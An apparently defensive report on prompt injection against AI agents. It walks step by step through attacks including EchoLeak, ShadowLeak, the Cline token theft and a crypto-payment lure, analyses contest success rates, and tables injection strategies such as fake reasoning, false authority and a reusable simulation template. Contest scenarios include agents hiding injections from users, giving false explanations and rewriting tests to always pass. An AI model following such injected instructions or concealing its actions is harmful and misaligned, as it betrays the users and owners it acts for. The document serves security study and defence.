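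Litvak then found that GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7 per cent of phishing emails and blocked only 3.8 per cent of legitimate ones when it was told to check whether the domain in the sender's address matched the domain in the link. But an attacker can get around this check by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the address and the link. The two domains matched in 73 of the phishing emails.

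| System prompt | Other phishing emails caught | Phishing emails with matching domains caught |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Check whether the domains match | 84.6% | 43.1% |

The models could recognise most of the matching-domain emails when the prompt gave only minimal instructions, so much of the failure came from the rule, which the models had followed correctly. Litvak examined 281 wrong decisions that came with a readable explanation. In 98 per cent of them, the model cited the matching domains as evidence that the email was legitimate. In one, it noticed that the link looked odd but decided that this didn't outweigh the match.

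A revised prompt allowed models to block a suspicious email even if the domains matched. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7 per cent of the matching-domain emails and blocked 8.2 per cent of legitimate mail. Under the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 98.6 per cent but blocked 51.9 per cent of legitimate mail, which would make it useless as an email assistant. Developers may therefore need to retest a working prompt when they switch models.

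The exact percentages deserve some caution. A model wrote the emails, and the sample of 73 is small enough that each model's result is uncertain by 10 to 12 percentage points. The domain rule also did better because an unusually high share of the legitimate emails, 98.4 per cent, had matching domains. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails whose domains didn't match, as happens when a colleague shares a link to an outside service, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them. The comparison between prompts is more convincing because the models and emails stayed the same.

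If a system prompt tells the agent to trust messages with a certain feature, the threat modeller should identify who can produce that feature. If the library's prompt says to trust emails with a staff signature, a stranger can exploit that rule by copying a signature. The stranger doesn't have to see the prompt, because such rules are easy to guess.

### Injection on the open web

Public web pages are the easiest entry point for researchers to survey. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google's researchers looked for common injection phrases, used the Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often because the page was an article about prompt injection.

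Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change an assistant's tone. Others promoted a business or tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data and others tried to delete files, but these attempts were crude. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

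Google also reported a 32 per cent rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive excludes most social media, where injections have also appeared.

In the same week, Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten live examples. Four were in HTML comments, four used styling or page attributes to hide text from view, one was in the page's metadata and one was in plain sight. One contained the details of a $5,000 PayPal payment for an agent to make, and another contained a command to delete files. Some look less sinister, such as a request for a poem about corn and an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise. Finding these instructions on a page doesn't show that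 any agent followed them.

Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani still thinks the templates shared between sites suggest organised tooling, but copying is an equally plausible explanation because the texts are so repetitive. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the cases they confirmed. The most common, found on 373 hosts, was only a request for random numbers.

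Khodayari and colleagues also supplied the counts missing from Google's report. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or roughly 8 affected pages per million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387 injections. Site operators had written 80.6 per cent of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, and contributors such as job advertisers 17.6 per cent. Visitors' comments and similar posts made up only 1.8 per cent, but they appeared on 81 hosts, so an agent can't safely follow instructions on a page just because the site's owner is reputable.

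These counts don't directly measure an agent's exposure. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) notes that 51.2 per cent of the combined total was in HTTP response headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. A browsing tool that passes only the page's text to the model never delivers the injections in those headers. However, trackr.live describes the count as a minimum, because the researchers searched for known phrases and would have missed an attack worded differently.

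Khodayari and colleagues then tested 13 models on summarising pages that contained injections, with the pages presented in four ways. Some smaller models followed the injections in up to 8 per cent of trials when given plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the format preserved the page's structure. That structure may help a model recognise that a sentence came from a comment or a hidden element. According to trackr.live, the researchers warn that the low rates for raw server responses don't show that raw responses are safer.

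An attack discovered in July 2026 looks more deliberate than the pranks. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a website offering a fake Python library. The site used hidden keywords to rank higher in search results and hidden instructions to tell AI agents how to pay a licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the fee to a few dollars to stay within an agent's spending limit. It also linked the attacker to ten code repositories connected with similar sites.

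In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models made the payment, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the amount requested on the site, so the wallet provides no evidence that an agent outside the test paid.

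## How tool access turns injected text into harm

In Zscaler's test, the website with the fake licence fee could take money only from agents that had a way to pay. A model without tools might have repeated the false claim to its user, who could have ignored it. The harm an injection can do therefore depends on what the owner has authorised the agent to do.

### The confused deputy

This kind of problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there.

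Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging information. He did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy argued that the failure occurred because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare granted the extra permission. A list of forbidden file names wouldn't have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have had good reasons to write there. Hardy preferred to replace names with capabilities. A capability identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so a customer who wanted output in a file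 would have to give the compiler a capability for that file. The customer in the story couldn't have done so for the billing records.

The library's assistant is in the compiler's position. It holds the librarian's authority and reads text from people who have none. Suppose a stranger's email persuades it to send the list of overdue loans to an outside address. The library's systems make three checks:

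1. Do the credentials belong to a real account? They do, because the orchestrator uses the librarian's.
2. May this librarian read the list of overdue loans? Yes, it is part of her job.
3. May this librarian send mail outside the library? Yes, she does it every day.

All three checks pass, and the log shows a librarian reading a list and sending an email, as she might have done to help a colleague at another library. Only the purpose is different, and the permission system doesn't record purposes. Access control checks who makes each call, so it doesn't detect the stranger, who made none.

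The library could give the assistant its own account with fewer rights. That would make the log clearer and reduce the possible damage, but any call within those rights would still be allowed.

Hardy's solution is also harder to apply to an agent. In the compiler, the code fixed the name of the statistics file and the customer supplied the name of the debugging file, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model's tool call doesn't show whose words led to it, so a programmer can't do the same.

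### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. In this kind of theft, which security engineers call exfiltration, the agent moves private data to a place the attacker can read.

The table shows what happens to the stranger's email if the library removes each ability in turn.

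| Version of the assistant | What the stranger's email can achieve | What the librarian loses |
|---|---|---|
| All three abilities | The stranger receives the list of overdue loans | Nothing |
| No private data: it can open only the public catalogue and the email it is answering | The stranger receives public information or his own words | Help with questions about loans |
| No untrusted content: it reads only text that staff have written | Nothing, because the email never enters the context window | Help with outside mail |
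| No outward communication: it can only show text to staff | The assistant may display the list, but the list stays in the library | Automatic replies |

Removing any one ability stops the theft, but the librarian then loses something she wanted from the assistant. It can also be hard to tell whether an ability is really gone. The third version would have to do without catalogue descriptions supplied by publishers. In the fourth version, the librarian restores the outward channel if she copies the assistant's text into an email without reading it.

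Ways to send data out are especially easy to miss. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can do it, even if it only loads an image, and so can a link the user clicks. A single tool can also provide all three abilities. He cites GitHub's official MCP server, which could read bug reports filed by strangers, open private code repositories, and propose code changes where the attacker could see them.

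According to Willison, companies have promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this kind that researchers reported in their products, usually by closing the channel that let data out. That stops the theft, but the model is still as likely to follow injected instructions as before. It also doesn't protect people who combine tools from different suppliers, since no single supplier controls the combination.

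If the assistant has long-term memory, the three abilities can combine across sessions, so the library should apply the test to everything the assistant can do over its lifetime.

### Harm without exfiltration

The trifecta describes data theft and omits many other harms. A hijacked agent can delete a mailbox without any private data to send. It can make a payment without knowing a secret, or change a reader's address in the library's records without contacting anyone outside. These attacks need only untrusted content and a tool that changes something. The Agents Rule of Two, a later proposal for limiting agents' authority, covers them by putting changes in the same category as outward communication.

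Hardy's story belongs in this group because Tymshare lost its billing records without anyone stealing them. Data theft is only one of seven goals that Dehghantanha says an attacker might have. Others include fraud, running up the owner's bills, and planting something that lets the attacker return. He separates goals that cause harm directly from those that mainly give the attacker more power, such as gaining extra privileges, because the second kind often helps the attacker achieve the first.

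In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated several such harms on OpenClaw, the agent that Zhao and colleagues also tested. They planted a false rule in the agent's memory, and it refused a harmless request in a later session. In another case, the agent assembled a chain of commands that each looked harmless but together used up the machine's resources when run. They also describe a vague request for a security check that led the agent to change the firewall and stop services until nobody could reach the machine. That outcome didn't require an attacker, because each step seemed reasonable given the one before. These are single demonstrations and don't show how often such failures happen.

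### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Its software searches these sources for relevant passages and adds them to the context window before the model writes an answer. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data from it with one email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and its number in public vulnerability records is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, published the company's account. Together with a later case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, it gives this sequence:

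1. The attacker emails an employee. The email addresses its instructions to a human reader and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through. It covers many ordinary office subjects, which makes Copilot more likely to retrieve part of it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about one of those subjects. The search returns the attacker's text together with internal material.
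3. The model follows the instructions. It picks the most sensitive information in the context window, adds it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server, and includes the address in its answer as the location of an image.
4. Copilot's software normally removes outside links from answers, but the attacker has asked for a way of writing links that the software doesn't recognise.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved domains, so the attacker has routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web addresses.
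6. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server, and the stolen information appears in that server's log.

The first three steps relied on language, although the second also used Copilot's normal permission to read the employee's files. The last three relied on ordinary web features. Copilot couldn't send email, so a list of its tools would have shown no way to send data out, but the browser provided one by loading an image.

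The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attacker also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer didn't reveal the source of the attack. According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in the context window, including earlier chat and retrieved documents. One answer would therefore reveal what the search had found, usually much less than the employee's whole mailbox.

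Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now removes this type of link, and embedded images, from incoming outside content. This makes it harder to get data out. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, which removes untrusted content but also prevents some useful answers.

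Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

Ravia claims that attacks before EchoLeak needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile source or could take only very limited data. This describes what was new better than Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. Their claim seems too strong, because the data belonged to a demonstration. Willison described EchoLeak at the time as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

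A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find private information in the inbox and visit a web address containing that information. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers or network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

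### The Cline release of February 2026

The case of Cline, an open-source coding agent, affected real users. Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public report of a problem). On 21 December 2025, they added an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model to read and respond to each new issue. This agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked.

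Three accounts cover what followed. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own, *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) is by the researcher who found the weakness, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) investigates who exploited it. The table gives the most likely sequence of events.

| Step | What happened | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An issue's title persuaded the agent that it needed to install an extra package | Language: the software copied the title into the agent's prompt |
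| 2 | The agent installed the package, which ran the attacker's code | Ordinary permission: the agent could run commands |
| 3 | That code filled the repository's cache, a shared store of reusable files, until GitHub deleted the genuine files, and then added altered ones | Ordinary permission: any automated job on the main branch could write to the cache |
| 4 | The job that publishes Cline's nightly test versions loaded the altered files, which stole its publishing credentials | Ordinary permission: the job used the shared cache and held the credentials |
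| 5 | Someone used one of the credentials to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool | Ordinary permission: the credential for test versions also worked for full releases |

Only the first step of the attack depended on language. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, the agent ran his package every time. The later steps used known methods, but attackers previously would have needed another way to run code inside the project's automated jobs, such as taking over a developer's account.

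Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January and received no useful reply, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which people install the command-line tool. The exposed token didn't appear on the page Cline used to check its work, so the page showed no active tokens. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working credentials. Khan told Cline, which answered that it had revoked everything.

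On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish Cline version 2.3.0. The release left Cline's own program unchanged but installed OpenClaw on users' machines without asking them. It was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads (*Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*). Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service.

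The unauthorised release is certain, but its link to the injection is slightly less certain. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from 28 January that contained an injection copied from Khan's public test repository. He has high confidence that the issue's author stole the credentials, and thinks the person was probably hunting for bugs rather than planning serious harm. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job a few days after that issue, but he couldn't establish that the attacker entered through the issue agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. Cline's account explains how an attacker could have obtained the token, but doesn't state that this attacker obtained it that way.

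Cline has since removed its issue agents and says any future ones will have read-only access and won't be able to run commands. Its publishing jobs no longer use the shared cache.

### Blast radius

Cline called the effect on users low, based on what the attacker did. Bargury was concerned with what the attacker could have done, and objected that the breach was as serious as such things get. Khan notes that Cline had celebrated 5 million installations, and the nightly job also held credentials for the editor extension that many of those users ran. Until Cline replaced those credentials on 9 February, a thief might have been able to use them to send malware to the extension's users.

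An agent's blast radius is the most harm it could do, if hijacked, with the authority it holds. Its list of permissions is only a starting point for working this out. Cline's issue agent had permission to read the code and write to issues, and the only secret directly within its reach was a key for Anthropic's service. Neither the permissions nor the key allowed it to publish software, but it could write to a cache that the publishing job trusted, so its blast radius included that job's authority.

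A threat modeller can therefore estimate a blast radius by listing everything the agent can change, finding the programs that act on those things, and adding what those programs can change in turn. Suppose the library's assistant can save files in a shared folder, and another program imports the folder into the readers' database each night. The assistant may then be able to alter the database, even though it has no password for the database.

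An attacker who hijacks a coding agent on a developer's own computer can often do extensive damage. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a test by Mozilla's security researchers in which the agent followed normal-looking setup instructions for a project. The files that the agent read contained no malicious code, but one package was designed to fail and suggest a command as the fix. The agent ran the command, which fetched hostile code from outside the project. This gave the attacker control of the computer with the developer's own privileges, which typically include access to passwords and keys for other systems.

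Standing credentials, which remain valid between tasks, increase the damage an attacker can do because they can be used without the agent and long after it has stopped. In the Cline case, someone used the token 20 days after the suspicious issue appeared and 8 days after Cline thought it had revoked the token. A flaw called RoguePilot let hidden instructions in a GitHub issue make GitHub's Copilot send a repository's access token to an attacker, who could then try to take over the repository directly. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, according to The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026).

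Even for a simple task, the choice of credential can make a large difference to how much harm a thief could do. If the library's assistant needs to look up one reader's loans, the library could give it a credential that opens only that record and expires after five minutes. A permanent credential for the whole database would also work, but a thief could use it to copy every reader's record. Cline now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens, so a thief can't steal one to use later, although hostile code inside the publishing job might still do harm while the job runs.

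Chains of agents can also enlarge the blast radius. Suppose the library splits its assistant into two agents. The first reads outside mail and writes summaries, but can't see readers' records or send anything. The second can see the records and send messages, but never reads outside mail. Neither agent alone has all three parts of the trifecta, but the pair does if the second acts on the first's summaries, because a stranger's instruction can pass through a summary to the agent that holds the records. Dehghantanha warns that attacks can spread this way through a group of agents that accept each other's messages without proper checks.

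Requiring a person to approve actions can limit the damage from an attack if the attacker can't get around the approval. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that the company Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could imitate a user's click and make the assistant carry out one of its built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. This was a conventional software fault, because the assistant didn't check that the click was real. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", which let the assistant read the mail silently.

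## What public attack competitions found

EchoLeak and the Cline release show that injected text can cause trouble in real products, but a few incidents can't show how often an attempt succeeds. Public attack competitions provide far more data on success rates. The organiser sets up simulated agents, chooses a harmful action for each one, and pays participants who make the agent carry it out.

HackAPrompt, an early competition from 2023, collected more than 600,000 prompts aimed at three language models. Contestants typed their attacks directly and the models had no tools, so the usual goal was to make a model output a forbidden phrase. Later competitions targeted agents, and Gray Swan, a security company, ran two of the largest on its Arena website.

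### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

The first of these competitions ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, competing for $171,800 in prizes.

In direct scenarios, the contestant talked to the agent. One agent acted as a medical clerk that could look up 100 patients but was instructed to open only the current user's record, and the contestant had to obtain someone else's. In indirect scenarios, the contestant could write only part of the data the agent read. In one example, a user asked a calendar assistant to find an exercise event for the weekend. The contestant wrote the description of one event in the search results and had to make the assistant delete all the user's appointments for 2025.

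Programs checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call. For goals that a program couldn't check, three language models voted. Contestants could appeal a rejection, with the final appeal going to a person at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Some false successes still got through. One contestant had to make an agent speak French, which its rules forbade, and did so by asking for the word "week-end" a hundred times. Another had to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, but instead convinced it that this insulin was ten times as concentrated. Zou and colleagues don't estimate how common such cases were.

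Gray Swan's (2025) counts for each model add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 attempts, or 3.5 per cent. The attack success rate was lowest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, at 1.47 per cent, and highest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 6.49 per cent. Contestants beat every model in every type of task it faced, so the models differed in how many attempts it took to beat them.

### Two success rates for one contest

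Zou and colleagues also report success rates by type of attack, and these are much higher:

| Goal | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopt an objective that conflicts with the rules | 7.0% | Not tested | 7.0% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

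The overall rate of 12.7 per cent is almost four times the 3.5 per cent calculated from Gray Swan's counts. Gray Swan divided successes by "chats", meaning every conversation a contestant had with an agent. Zou and colleagues say they divided by "user sessions", but they don't define a session or say how many sessions each cell of the table covers.

The table's average success rate is too high to be a rate per chat. No model's per-chat rate was above 6.49 per cent, and an average can't be higher than the highest rate in it, however it is weighted.

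The table may count only the attacks that contestants submitted for judging. In Gray Swan's second contest, people could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Successes came to 3.2 per cent of attempts and 12.8 per cent of submissions, very close to the two figures from the first contest. If the 62,137 successes in the first contest were 12.7 per cent of submissions, there were about 490,000 submissions, or 27 per cent of the chats. That number is plausible, but Zou and colleagues don't confirm that the table counts only submissions.

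So a threat model shouldn't use 27.1 per cent as the chance that any given injection works. The ratio between the indirect and direct success rates is more useful, since both presumably have the same kind of denominator. Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the two kinds of attack used different scenarios and some of the indirect goals may have been easier.

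### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's second contest dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The contest had 41 scenarios, but the models' success rates exclude four from a trial round.

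An attempt went as follows:

1. The contestant saw a conversation in which a user had asked an agent to do something harmless.
2. The contestant filled in a blank in the data the agent was about to read, such as the body of an email, a comment in some code or an advertisement on a web page.
3. The agent read the data and took one turn, in which it could call several tools before answering the user.
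4. The contestant read the agent's response and decided whether to submit the attack for judging.

The contestant knew exactly which action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed, including the details of the tool call. The action was always related to the user's task. For example, an agent checking for urgent email had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A coding agent had to rewrite a test so that it always passed.

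The attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because people tend to read an agent's final answer rather than the long record of its tool calls. For example, an attack that made an agent post a one-star review when the user had asked for five stars succeeded only if the agent also told the user that the five-star review was up.

Up to two judges checked each submission. One was a program that determined whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The other was a language model that scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether it concealed the injection and whether it gave a false explanation. Every score had to exceed 7. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the program and so didn't test concealment, and two used only the language model.

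The concealment requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and satisfied the second judge in about 53 per cent of those cases, for a published success rate of 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied the second judge in only 24 per cent of such cases, so its published rate of 0.5 per cent implies that it took the harmful action in about 2 per cent of attempts.

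Which figure matters depends on whether the harm can still be prevented. If the library's assistant drafts a misleading reply but mentions something odd about the email, the librarian can stop the reply. The 2 per cent figure is the better guide when the assistant has already sent readers' records to a stranger, because telling the librarian then doesn't get them back.

### Results by model and type of agent

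Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, but at widely different rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate at 0.5 per cent, followed by two smaller models from the same family, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and contestants succeeded against it in all 37 scenarios that counted, compared with 13 for Claude Opus 4.5.

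More capable models weren't reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found only a weak relationship that could easily be due to chance (a correlation of −0.31 across 13 models). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. They think a developer's training methods matter more than general ability. Zou and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in the first contest, where attacks succeeded almost equally often against GPT-4o and the much larger GPT-4.5.

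Training a model specifically to resist injection didn't guarantee a good result. Meta's 70-billion-parameter SecAlign, one of the 13 models, had done well in its developers' own test. Dziemian and colleagues later collected up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario. They found 217 against SecAlign and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, even though they couldn't test SecAlign in scenarios that needed images.

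The contest covered three types of agent:

| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use (shopping, health care, finance, home devices) | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use (reading screenshots and operating the mouse and keyboard) | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

This order doesn't hold for every model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often in computer use (16.2 per cent) than in tool use (8.9 per cent), as did attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1 per cent compared with 0.6).

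The low rate for coding agents shouldn't reassure developers too much, because the scenarios differed in realism. The coding conversations came from records of real sessions, whereas a language model invented some of the tool results in the tool-use scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the models had seen material like the coding sessions in their safety training. If so, the difference in rates partly reflects how familiar the material was, and the tool-use rate might fall in a more realistic test.

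### Transfer from one model to another

An attacker can practise on one model, where nobody is watching for him, and then use whatever works against the agent he wants to hijack. To test how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest against all 13 models and two new ones.

The results depended heavily on which model the attack had originally beaten:

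| Model the attacks had beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks therefore transferred well from strong models to weak ones and badly in the other direction. Only 44 attacks in the collection came from Opus, so the first row is less certain than the others. But Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern among the 2025 models. They also found that attacks transferred well between models from the same developer.

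Dziemian and colleagues infer that the attacks that beat strong models exploit a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions. A more mundane explanation is that an attack has to be good to beat a strong model, and a good attack will usually beat a weak one too. The transfer results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Under either explanation, if the library runs its assistant on a cheap model with weak resistance, it has to worry about attacks developed for other models, including those nobody has tried on its own model. If it uses one of the most resistant models, attacks developed on cheap, freely available models will mostly fail.

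The replay also changed the ranking of the weaker models. Of the collected attacks, 53 per cent succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, 51 per cent against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, and 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the weakest model in the contest. Only 16 per cent succeeded against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the contest. Opus remained the strongest at 2.5 per cent, although the collection included the 44 attacks that had already beaten it. Which model is most vulnerable may therefore depend on whether attackers adapt to it or reuse existing attacks.

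### One template in 21 scenarios

Most contestants adapted their attacks to the scenario, but a few found wording they could reuse almost unchanged. To identify these cases, Dziemian and colleagues converted each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and linked any two attacks whose lists were very similar. Five of the linked groups covered at least three scenarios.

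The largest group contained 63 attacks built on one template. Attackers told the agent that it was in a simulated environment and presented their own text as the simulation's control panel. Versions of this template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attackers could adapt it to another task by changing a sentence or a few words.

All 63 attacks came from one contestant, and each of the next three groups also had a single author. Creating the template therefore took one inventive person, and anyone who obtained it could have used it afterwards without the same skill.

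The figure of 21 counts scenarios in which at least one version worked at least once against some model. It leaves out the versions that failed, so it is not a success rate. Zou and colleagues give a more direct measure for a template from the first contest. It produced violations in 58 per cent of the scenarios they tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B.

### Common strategies

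Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. The table describes some of these and gives the average success rate of the attempts that used them.

| Strategy | What the attacker's text does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| False reasoning | Imitates the model's private reasoning, with the decision already made | 4.3% |
| Suppressed doubt | Tells the agent not to examine the request | 4.1% |
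| Rewards and threats | Promises praise or threatens a penalty | 4.0% |
| False boundaries | Imitates the markers between messages, so that the data seems to have ended | 4.0% |
| Invented conversation | Adds messages in which the user appears to ask for the action | 3.7% |
| Simulation | Presents the situation as a game, test or fiction | 3.7% |
| False authority | Claims to come from the user, a developer or an administrator | 3.4% |
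| Urgency | Claims that there is no time to check | 3.3% |
| Redefined words | Gives a dangerous action a harmless meaning | 1.9% |
| Emotional appeal | Tries to build sympathy or rapport | 1.6% |

Several of the more successful strategies make data look like it came from a more trusted source, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found. Common methods in the first contest also included fake system instructions, fake reasoning, and claims that a new session had begun.

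The exact ranking of strategies means little. Each attempt used about four strategies on average, so one success raises the average for several of them, and most are within about a percentage point of each other. The simulation strategy averaged an ordinary 3.7 per cent, even though the contest's most reusable template used it. How well an attacker carries out a strategy evidently matters a great deal, and a defender who blocked the top-ranked strategies would leave attackers many others.

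The best attack strategies also differed between types of agent. Only one, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, was among the top three for more than one type.

### Contests with other rules

In both Gray Swan contests, the attacker's text was certain to reach the agent. This was not always true in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, which ran in the winter of 2024–25. Contestants emailed a simulated mail assistant and tried to make it send a message to a specified address. In some levels, the assistant saw the attacker's email only if its search retrieved it. The email also had to get past defences, including classifiers that looked for injections, and persuade the model to make the right tool call. The 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct attacks.

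These stages are closer to what a stranger writing to the library's assistant would face, and EchoLeak had to get through similar ones. A threat model that uses a success rate from Gray Swan's contests should include a separate estimate of how often the text would reach the model.

In 2025, Pangea, a company that sold security filters for AI applications, ran an online game in which players made more than 300,000 attempts to talk chatbots into revealing secrets. Players attacked the chatbots directly, so the results are of little use for estimating what a hostile email or web page could do. Pangea also had an interest in publicising the danger.

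### The chances of a skilled attacker

Dziemian and colleagues reasonably describe their rates as "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability". Contestants could see the whole conversation before they wrote anything and knew the exact action they had to cause, whereas someone who writes to the library doesn't know what the librarian will ask her assistant or which tools it has. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off any filters they normally run alongside their models. Most models ran with reasoning mode off, and the one model tested both ways seemed to resist attacks better with it on.

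The 0.5 per cent success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 is an average over roughly 12,000 attempts, including rough drafts, small variations and ideas that never worked. A skilled attacker could exceed that rate by testing attacks in private and sending the victim only the one that worked best.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks on the models they had beaten, the Claude and GPT models failed again at least half the time. Someone who already had a working attack on Opus would have about an even chance of success in the same scenario, a hundred times the published average success rate.

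In the first contest, Gray Swan's leaderboard ranked people by "unique breaks", and the top five tied at exactly 924. That is 44 scenarios times 21 models, so it was probably the maximum score (the contest had 22 models, but one may have been added late). If so, five people each beat nearly every model in every scenario within a month, while the average success rate was 3.5 per cent.

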